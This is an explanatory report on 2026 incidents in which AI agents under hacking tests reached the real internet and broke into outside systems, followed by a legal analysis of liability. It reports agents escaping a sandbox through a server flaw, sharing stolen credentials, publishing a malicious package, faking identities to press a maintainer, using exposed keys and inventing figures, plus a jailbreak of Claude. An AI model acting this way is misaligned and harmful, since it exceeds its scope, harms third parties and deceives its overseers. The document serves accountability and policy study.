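# Rules on what AI agents may and may not do, after the autonomous hacking incidents of 2026

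## The 2026 incidents and the terms used to discuss them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an online account. Companies use agents to write software, gather information and look for security weaknesses. During 2026, four large AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside computer systems or real people without being told to. Most of these agents were working on hacking exercises and extended them to the real internet. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have since disagreed about how to define which actions an agent may take, and about who should be held responsible when an agent exceeds those limits.

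### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began with a routine test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells to the public, and the other was a research prototype it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep their actions from reaching other systems. These sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages through a server that OpenAI ran internally.

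In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI traced the intrusion to 8 July, when agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the public internet. They also turned the server into a message board, where agents working on separate tasks swapped tools and findings. Several inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

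Between 11 and 13 July the agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, the units that process users' datasets, and took full control of at least one production machine. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing clusters, collected credentials for its cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

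Early accounts were simpler. CTV News wrote that "an AI agent" had breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI's investigation found many agents, in separate test runs, building on one another's work. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, called the stronger of the two models "pre-release" (OpenAI, 2026), and a week later the company corrected the impression that an upcoming product was involved. The technical report attributes most of the intrusion to the research prototype and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. The escape also took place over several weeks. Agents had been reaching the internet through the same server since 26 May, and in late June they obtained administrator rights on it. Their activity knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7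 July, the day before the new breakout.

Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered the intrusion separately. Hugging Face noticed it in the week of 13 July and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff connected the two investigations and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

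Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. When it announced this, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the incident to the police as an attack. OpenAI later added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data, and had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a Hugging Face user's account. In the same weeks, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

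### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to review their own records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began its review on 23 July and examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. All three occurred during "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, had supplied the environments. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

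In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic rates this as the most serious impact of the three incidents. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including a scanner at a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July but could not at first reach one of them.

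AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents live internet access during a hacking exercise on simulated networks, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

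The remaining corporate disclosures also involve Irregular. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise, after mistaking it for the simulated target. Meta confirmed in August that a model had exploited a weakness in an outside service during an Irregular test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that it also changed the outside company's internal systems. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in public repositories in the other two. Google says the model behaved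 well because it withdrew each time it recognised a real company. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, disagreed, telling the Wall Street Journal that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026).

It is hard to say how many separate events these add up to. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures that came after Anthropic's to a single exercise in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain. If so, several companies have reported the same mistake, and adding up their announcements would overstate the number of causes. The explanation does not cover everything, since Anthropic places its three incidents in three different exercises and Google counts three victims.

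Some incidents happened outside hacking exercises. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in ways it had not intended. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, list two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data. In the clearest confirmed case, an agent used login details it found exposed online to access the Census data. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports OpenAI's admission that the agent should not have done so, although the information was public. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, also found an unsuccessful attempt to break into a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, apparently by an OpenAI agent. OpenAI was still investigating that attempt at the end of September, and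 Transluce could not attribute some similar activity on other government sites to anyone. A graver case, the breach in June of an Australian government website on public health, has had less attention. OpenAI's review also identified that breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

These government cases matter because, by OpenAI's account, most of the activity under review consisted of ordinary research tasks such as looking up public information. An example that OpenAI published on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also involved an ordinary research task. A model asked for a set of earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that when this failed, the model made up the figures.

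### Test conditions and what the counts measure

In nearly all the tests that produced an intrusion, the tester had removed some of the protections that surround a model when customers use it, and the agent could reach the internet. Testers remove protections to learn about a model's most dangerous capabilities, which a filter that blocks hacking requests would hide. Semafor reports that this is the general practice in Irregular's exercises, and that the firm has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

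| Tests | Internet access | Protections | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | None intended; agents exploited a flaw to obtain it | No filters against dangerous hacking, no product instructions to the model, no automatic review of risky actions | One intrusion by many agents |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Open by mistake | No misuse filters or live monitoring; the models kept their safety training | 6 of 141,006 runs |
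| AISI | Open by design | No misuse filters | 10 of 122 runs |
| Google and Meta, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Reduced, if Semafor's general description holds | Three companies (Google), one company (Meta) |

The two counts that come with a denominator give rates almost two thousand times apart, at about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for AISI. The gap mostly reflects how the runs were chosen and what was counted, rather than how dangerous the models are, since Mythos 5 appears in both. Anthropic searched a large, mixed collection of past runs and counted only cases in which Claude got into somebody's systems. AISI ran one difficult challenge repeatedly, with the internet open, and included failed attempts in its count. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its limits. The 19 actions are also not independent,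 because most belong to a single line of activity by one agent, whose abandoned accounts and notes later agents picked up. By model, the AISI figures are 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined, which are too small to rank the models with any confidence.

This evidence does not give a failure rate for products that people use. That would require a sample of ordinary tasks, run with the usual protections and a fixed definition of failure. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made a partial comparison by rerunning ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in its products. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic maintains that its standard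 safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are describing their own products, and OpenAI's experiment used a hacking test rather than ordinary tasks.

The counts could also be too low, because they include only what reviewers found. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intruder. The Census case and the hunt for access keys suggest that an agent can take a stranger's credentials even when its task does not involve hacking. The incidents show that current agents can do these things and sometimes do, but how often they do so in daily use is unknown.

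### Attacks that people direct

News coverage often groups the incidents above with cases in which criminals and spies use AI to break into computers. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* describes a hacker who talked Claude out of its initial refusals and had it find weaknesses in government networks and write programs to exploit them. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) covers Google's May 2026 report that it had caught hackers using AI for break-ins. In such cases a person chose the victim and used AI as a tool to get the result they wanted, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

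The difference lies in what people intended, which is why it matters so much in law, but a victim may not be able to see it. In its first announcement, Hugging Face described a campaign by an "actor" and speculated about whether the attacker had tampered with a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one. It had records of thousands of hostile actions. Its investigation also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, but on 16 July Hugging Face still could not say which model had powered the agents.

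### Agent, operator, scope and authorisation

Much of the argument over rules depends on words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The open-source case at AISI helps distinguish them because a different party held each role.

The *agent* was Mythos 5 together with the tools that let it act over many steps. Its *developer*, the organisation that trained the underlying model, was Anthropic. Its *operator*, the organisation that ran the agent and set its task, was AISI. At OpenAI in July, one company filled both roles. AISI had placed the agent in a *sandbox*, which shielded the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the sandbox had an open connection to the internet, so it gave outsiders less protection than it gave AISI.

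*Scope* means the actions and systems that the operator's task covers, whether stated or implied. According to OpenAI's 4 August account of the same exercise, the agents were to attack certain simulated networks and retrieve a flag. The prompt named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet. Scope therefore depends partly on interpretation, though no sensible reading of the task would include deceiving a volunteer programmer.

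*Permission* is a narrower, purely technical term for what an agent is able to do with the accounts, tools and network access it has received. The AISI agent could open accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and propose changes to other people's projects, because it had a working internet connection and the site allows anyone to do so. Permission and scope often differ. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the package server so that they could install software. The agents also used it to leave each other messages, which was outside their scope even though the login permitted it and they exploited no flaw.

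*Authorisation* is consent to an action from the owner of the system it affects. AISI could authorise an attack on the simulated networks because it owned them, but no wording of the task could have authorised an attack on the open-source project, which it did not own. An operator's instruction never supplies this consent, and neither does a working password. The Census Bureau, for example, had not agreed to the use of a login that an agent found on the internet. Company statements sometimes use the term loosely. OpenAI calls the scope of AISI's test its "authorization boundary", but the scope matched what AISI could authorise only because AISI owned everything within it.

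The same action can be technically possible, outside the task and unlawful. The agent was able to submit malicious code to the project, but its task did not cover doing so. The people who ran the project, or who would have installed the code, had not consented, and in most countries a person who knowingly introduces malicious code without such consent commits a crime. If AISI had written a task broad enough to cover the submission, those people still would not have consented. The terms alone do not settle whether AISI or Anthropic could be liable for an act that neither intended.

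### What "regulatory clarity" can mean

Calls for clearer regulation of agents can refer to two different things, which lawyers call rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what a duty requires. A driver can know before setting out what the law forbids, and a court has to establish only how fast the car was going. A standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, leaves this open until something has happened. A court or regulator then decides whether the conduct was good enough in the circumstances.

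A rule could forbid agents to use another person's or organisation's login unless their operator supplied it. Such a rule is easy to state, and a company could build it into its software. It would prohibit the conduct at Hugging Face, in the Census case and in Google's three breaches. It would not cover the AISI agent's false identities, because the agent had created those accounts itself. It would also forbid some useful work, such as searching for employees' leaked passwords at their company's request and testing whether they still work. Precise rules tend to allow some harmful acts and forbid some useful ones, because their writers have to guess at future cases.

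A standard might instead require operators to take reasonable care to keep agents within their scope. That would cover the false identities but not the password check. However, operators would be uncertain what the standard required, and one planning a test in June 2026 could not have looked it up. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A court would have to decide when accepting that risk stopped being reasonable, and might well give one answer for April 2026, before anyone had disclosed an incident, and another for August.

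Legal systems often use rules and standards together. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly. Standards become more definite as regulators publish guidance and courts decide cases, so a company can ask for clarity without asking for a list of forbidden actions.

Whatever form it takes, the law applies to companies and people, because an agent cannot own money, appear in court or serve a sentence. A statute that reads "an agent may not do this" works only by giving someone a duty to prevent it. A developer or operator can put the same rule in the agent's instructions or train the model to follow it, but these measures may fail even when the legal duty is clear. The law must also assign the duty to the right party. In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic wrote in the prompt that Claude had no internet access, Irregular supplied an environment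 with access, and neither company noticed the contradiction. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A law that places duties on "the operator" would first have to establish which company that was.

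## Existing hacking law and the case for extending liability

Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in the United States, whatever tool the intruder uses. Some lawmakers and lawyers therefore think the country should make developers and operators pay for the harm their AI agents cause, and leave the companies to find the right limits, rather than write a new list of things agents may not do. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calls this the "if you break it, you pay for it" principle, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

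The case for this approach is that developers know much more than legislators about how their agents behave and how to make them safer. A developer can see what its agents do over thousands of runs, what a tighter sandbox would cost and which useful work it would block. What legislators learn about this goes out of date with the next model. Suppose a company could spend $50,000 a year on extra monitoring that would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million intrusion from 2% to 1%. On average, the monitoring would prevent $100,000 of harm a year. A company that has to pay for intrusions would therefore buy it, even if no legislator knew that such monitoring existed. If the victims bore the loss, the monitoring would save the company nothing, so it would have no financial reason to buy it.

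How far existing law already creates this incentive depends largely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute of 1986.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Hugging Face intrusion

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) lists three of the CFAA's offences in its discussion of the incidents: intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage. The first fits the Hugging Face facts best. Victims can also sue, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out five elements for a civil claim based on that first offence: the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information, did so from a protected computer, and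 caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reads *access* to mean entering a computer system. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained administrator-level access to several clusters, so entry plainly occurred. It is less obvious whether OpenAI itself entered, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity bears on this.

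OpenAI's agents lacked *authorisation* to access Hugging Face's systems. The leading case is Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which a company logged in to Facebook with passwords that users had willingly shared. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter broke the law. Hugging Face's position is stronger than Facebook's was, because the account holders had never shared their credentials with OpenAI's agents, which also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

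The agents *obtained information*, including four private code repositories. Hugging Face's machines were *protected computers*, a term that covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

The statute defines *damage* and *loss* separately. Damage is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, so the extent of the damage is open to argument. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, which very probably cost more than $5,000.

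*Intent* is the difficult element of the claim. Under Justice Department policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The defendant need not have known that the access was illegal. Just Security describes the same general rule for crimes that require a person to act "knowingly". But somebody must have known what was happening, and between 11 and 13 July nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the conduct would probably fall within the CFAA's prohibitions if a human had performed it, but no individual directed it.

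### Why nobody's intent seems to count

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the gap at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts of the intrusion, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession inside it. When employees commit a crime in the course of their work, and at least partly for the employer's benefit, US courts can treat their intent as the company's own. An employee who broke into Hugging Face to improve a test score could therefore make OpenAI guilty of a crime.

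Software does not fit this rule. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it and says it cannot be an agent in the legal sense, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The firm points out that this usually hurts companies, because they cannot blame the software for a bad contract or a wrong answer to a customer. For a crime that requires intent, it helps them, because an instrument has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner, and the owner did not want the break-in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, makes a similar argument in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, saying that even if an agent acted intentionally in some sense, it would be hard to attribute that intent to the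 company.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter other people's computers, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI built a sandbox to prevent its agent from doing so, so the precedent helps the company more than Schneier's question implies.

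Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, does not fill the gap either, because the CFAA punishes reckless damage only after an intentional entry. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If he means the CFAA, prosecutors would still need an intentional entry.

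A more promising route for prosecutors is wilful blindness, which courts accept as a substitute for knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine could reach a company that deploys very capable agents and avoids asking how they get their results. For OpenAI, the important period would be early July. Its agents had been reaching the internet since 26 May, their activity knocked out the package server on 4 July, and the company restarted its tests three days later. If staff suspected by then that agents were getting out and chose not to look, a prosecutor would have some basis for arguing wilful blindness. If they believed their repairs had stopped the agents from getting out, they were careless at most,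 which would not be enough.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents could do this. His argument is weaker for a criminal charge than it first appears, because knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that a particular agent is about to break into a particular company. Similarly, a large building firm can be sure that, over enough projects, a worker will die on one of its sites, but that does not mean it knowingly kills anyone. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, so before any single run it had good reason to expect none. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, in 10 of 122 runs. An operator that repeated AISI's exercise unchanged a few hundred times could hardly claim to be surprised by such actions, though a prosecutor would still have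 to persuade a court that statistical near-certainty counts as knowledge.

Alston & Bird distinguishes three cases by what the user asked for. A user who tells an agent to hack is guilty under ordinary hacking law. A user who gives a broad instruction to an agent with known hacking ability may be guilty if unauthorised access was foreseeable enough. Intent is very hard to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have expected. The Hugging Face intrusion falls between the second and third cases, because OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software, but only inside the test. Alston & Bird adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions would strengthen a case against an operator. OpenAI had switched off several protections for the test, though a jury might accept its reasons.

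Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA to address these hacks. Alston & Bird wrote in late July that no court had yet considered criminal liability under the CFAA for an agent's autonomous hacking.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent did so in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can browse and buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. It tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that the access was probably unauthorized once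 Amazon had refused it, even if the customer had agreed. The reasoning was close to that of Power Ventures.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges looked at which computers exchanged data. The Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and contacts Amazon from there. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do next but never communicate with Amazon's servers. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

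The court then considered whether Perplexity had used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers. It decided that the user had entered them, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, and the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, by which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA's wording is the same for civil and criminal cases, so Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

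The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, so the court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It left tort claims open, and Cooley notes that a company with more control over its agent, or whose servers contacted the target directly, might still count as the one gaining access. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place. The case now returns to the district court.

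An agent acting on instructions has a person behind each important step. A Comet user wants to enter the Amazon account, has the password and chooses the errand, so the court could attribute both the entry and the intention to that user. At Hugging Face the agents acted uninstructed, and there was no such person. They ran on OpenAI's systems with no customer's computer in between, so on the court's reasoning OpenAI is more exposed than Perplexity on the question of access. But the claim would fail under either of two views a court might take. If the court treated OpenAI as the user of its own tool, OpenAI would have entered Hugging Face without intending to. If it held that a tool cannot enter anything and that nobody directed this one, no person would have entered at all.

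The same difficulty can arise with ordinary users. In the example OpenAI published in September, a model that was asked for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them. If the person who makes the request is the one who "accesses", a user with an innocent request becomes the intruder, again without intent. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what the makers of agents do to help their users. The maker will become the responsible party at some point that nobody has yet defined. He warns that defining it case by case will produce inconsistent results and high legal costs.

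Many agents now run on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine. For those agents, the detail that protected Perplexity disappears.

### What a negligence claim would require

A negligence claim avoids the problem of intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and caused a loss by that failure. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for precautions in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L), or B < P × L. In the monitoring example above, B is $50,000 and P × L is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, so a company that left out the monitoring would be negligent.

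Such numbers are rarely available in real cases, and much of the argument would be about what a company could have foreseen. Seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the research paper that introduced ExploitGym in May 2026, two months before the intrusion. In that study, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 hidden answers, but only 120 counted because it had found the other 90 through a different weakness from the one assigned. OpenAI staff were among the paper's sixteen authors. The study is therefore good evidence that the company knew its models ignored the intended route to an answer, but weaker evidence that it should have expected them to leave the test and attack another business. The trouble with the package server in June and early July was a more direct warning, if staff understood its cause.

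Kajunju's point about repetition is stronger in negligence law than in criminal law, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have expected and doesn't require proof of actual knowledge. The Indian Express reports that legal experts also think the more often agents break into outside systems, the harder it is to call the next case unforeseeable. Companies could still argue that removing protections during tests was normal practice. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find a whole industry careless.

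The type of loss could also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. Courts in many US states restrict negligence claims for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and Hugging Face's losses were mostly the cost of investigating and rebuilding. The CFAA expressly covers such costs, but it requires intent, and its civil claim excludes suits for the negligent design of software.

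Claimants could sue the developer, the operator or even the company whose systems the agent breached, if they had suffered a loss such as that of their data as its customers. The defendants could then sue one another, much as a shop that sells a faulty product can sue its manufacturer. In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, a victim could plausibly have sued both companies and let them argue over who should have noticed the open connection. California's Assembly Bill 316 already prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that others share the blame.

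Ohm and others would go beyond negligence to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agent causes however careful it was. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made a negligence argument to the Associated Press. He compared a developer to the owner of a tiger who put no lock on the cage, and said the owner is responsible for the missing lock. US law has traditionally gone further with wild animals and made the keeper pay even when the lock was good, because keeping a tiger is dangerous in itself and the owner chose to do it. Under strict liability, a court would not have to judge whether OpenAI's sandbox was secure enough, and OpenAI would have a reason to consider how many such tests to run as well as how carefully to run each one. The drawback is that careful companies would pay as much per accident as careless ones, which could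 discourage testing that makes models safer.

A lawsuit in California may be an early sign of how courts will approach these questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit organisation, has sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and its hacking statute, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit read the hacking statute as covering a person who causes access as well as one who gains it, so it might apply to a developer whose agents broke in without being told to. OpenAI is contesting the suit and, as Dickinson Wright reports, points to its published technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that fell short of its safety standards.

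### The Senate hearing and the AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke, held by a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. He argued that agents are products, and that whoever makes a product recklessly should pay if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He also predicted that developers would take more care over how they train models if they knew they would be liable. He and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products so that people they harm could sue. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticised the bill, which requires reasonable care, as a setback for American AI and the economy.

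Ohm agreed with Hawley on the need for accountability, but he put more weight on existing law. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he praised the common law, which judges have built up over centuries of decisions, as flexible enough for new situations. He also suggested the Federal Trade Commission could act under its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. He saw a limited role for criminal law because it requires proof of intent, which legislators defined with people in mind.

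The senators did not agree on what to do next. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition, in line with President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The day before, the White House had announced safety commitments signed by AI executives, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

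On 1 October Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable under the CFAA for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop an operator or developer that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence.

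| Basis of liability | Who is liable | Fault required | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA today | The person who gains access | Intentional access, knowing the facts that make it unauthorised | Criminal penalties; damages and court orders |
| Negligence | Any company that owed the victim care | Failure to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Damages |
| The bill, for operators | Whoever knowingly runs the agent | Recklessness about hacking damage or loss | Criminal and civil liability; court orders |
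| The bill, for developers | Whoever built the agent | Knowledge, or reason to know, that it can hack, and no reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil liability; court orders |

The operator's offence would drop the requirement that defeats a CFAA case over Hugging Face. The operator would have to know that it was running an agent, but not that the agent was breaking in. The first kind of knowledge is easy to prove for a planned test, and harder when an employee has started an agent without telling the company. It is less clear whose recklessness counts. Read literally, MeriTalk's summary refers to reckless behaviour by the agent, and a court would struggle to decide what that means for software. Hawley's own description, in a *Washington Post* article that preceded the bill, refers to users who deploy agents recklessly, and courts know how to assess recklessness by a person or company.

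For developers, the bill as announced goes further than Hawley's article, which proposed charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime. The bill also covers companies that merely had reason to know, a standard closer to negligence than to a guilty mind. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies should face prison if they do not develop the technology responsibly. American law rarely imprisons people for carelessness, though there are precedents for punishing executives who did not know of an offence. In food and drug cases, for instance, the Supreme Court has upheld minor criminal convictions of managers who had the power to prevent a violation.

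Under the bill, the argument in a case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident would shift almost entirely to whether the company's safeguards were reasonable, including its decisions to connect the sandbox to a package server and to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it could not deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was running the test to find out how well they did so. The AISI case would be harder because the developer and the operator were different organisations. A court would have to decide whether a developer acts reasonably when it gives a government tester a model without misuse filters.

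The power to seek court orders may not prevent an AI agent from causing damage the first time. Attempt and conspiracy normally require intent to commit the crime. If no one intends a break-in, an attorney general would probably have to wait until an agent had caused some damage before seeking an order to prevent a repetition.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

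### How companies would learn what is reasonable

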